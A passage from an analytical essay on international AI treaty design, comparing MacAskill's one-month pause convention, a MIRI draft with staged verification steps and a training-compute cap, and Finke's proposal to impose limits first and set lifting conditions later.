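An institution helps if it has something definite to administer. Another contributor to the collection Parson reviewed concluded that vague duties combined with a weak organisation almost guarantee stagnation.

An expiry date can persuade reluctant governments to sign, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also sets the date when the leading country has to bargain again, possibly as an equal. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to their 1972 Interim Agreement after it expired, though by then the Soviet Union gave up little by doing so.

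None of this fully deals with a follower that signs and waits. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A notice period is useful only if the other parties can act on the warning.

### MacAskill's one-month convention

The philosopher William MacAskill, in a note for the research group Forethought, proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month. The pause would begin when a panel of experts, guided by agreed benchmarks, decided that an "intelligence explosion" was starting, meaning that AI was about to speed up technological progress enormously. During that month, governments would meet to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and many other issues. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused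 too, though the United States would probably still make the main decisions.

A month is a tolerable delay, since the United States would lose only about a seventh of a seven-month lead even if China kept working throughout. MacAskill admits that a month might be too long for a leader only a few months ahead, and that it gives rivals more time to steal models. He thinks the rivals would gain more by attending.

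A month is also very little time to write treaties. MacAskill compares the plan to the founding of the United Nations. The conference that finished the UN Charter lasted two months and started from a draft that the great powers had written the year before. MacAskill expects much of the drafting for his plan to happen in advance too, as it often does before a constitutional convention.

Parson's objections to triggers also apply to the expert panel. Reports already differ on how much AI is speeding up research. A panel could rule on the dispute, but a government with a lot to lose could reject the ruling. But a commenter on the proposal pointed out that some countries might make larger concessions because they think the threshold will never be reached.

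The United States could announce the pause and appoint the panel within months, since neither step needs a foreign signature. China could promise to attend the convention. The convention could probably produce political commitments, a framework and perhaps an extension of the pause, but it could not produce a dozen treaties with working verification. Even checking that China had paused would require both governments to agree beforehand on access for inspectors.

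### First steps in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also list steps that could begin before governments are ready for the full agreement. These include tracking AI chips, opening hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and sharing the locations of large data centres. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 is a first step toward such hotlines.

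The draft also describes a possible path in three stages. In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. In the second, each government would confidentially report its most consequential AI systems to the other every year and give notice of very large training runs. The two governments would negotiate limits only in the third stage.

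Governments could sign most of the first two stages within months, because these resemble statements and channels that governments have already agreed to. The data-centre list would be harder to agree on. China could not take the list back after handing it over, so the United States would gain a lasting advantage. But the list would also identify targets, and the full draft would allow parties to attack AI facilities as a last resort. The Soviet Union similarly worried about revealing its uranium deposits under the Baruch Plan.

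The ban on large training runs could not be ready so soon. The draft prohibits runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. It assumes that one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so *n* such chips reach the limit in

10²⁴ / (*n* × 10¹⁵) seconds.

The deadlines for registering groups of chips follow this formula closely.

| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline for registration |
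|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule sensibly deals first with the chips that could be used to break the limit fastest. But by day 1, when the agreement enters into force, governments would already need to know where the biggest data centres are and have trained people ready to enter them. This alone makes the early steps worth taking, and an intelligence agency can start tracking chips without anyone's permission.

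### Limits first, conditions for lifting them later

In a July 2026 paper, Finke proposes reversing the order of the Vienna Convention, which left its limits for later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, the limits on training would apply at once, and the parties would decide later when to relax them. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

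Finke would let a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a figure based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to compete, the members would need to be free to respond before it finished building a data centre. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing state would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Finke's terms would be much easier to sign, but they would also make it easier for a follower to catch up inside the agreement and then leave.

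Governments could probably agree within months on the five-year term, the notice period and the new organisation's mandate. They might also make a political commitment to freeze the size of training runs at roughly the current level. A lower cap, verified by inspectors, would bring back the arguments that make a full settlement slow. Finke's design removes only the argument about when the limits should end.

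The parties would face that argument again in the fifth year, when China might no longer be behind. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. Any party that wanted the limits gone could block an extension by refusing it. The Montreal Protocol's second cut in CFCs, by contrast, was set to take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI agreement could likewise keep its limits until the parties agreed to relax them, but each government would then bargain harder before signing, so the agreement would take longer to conclude.
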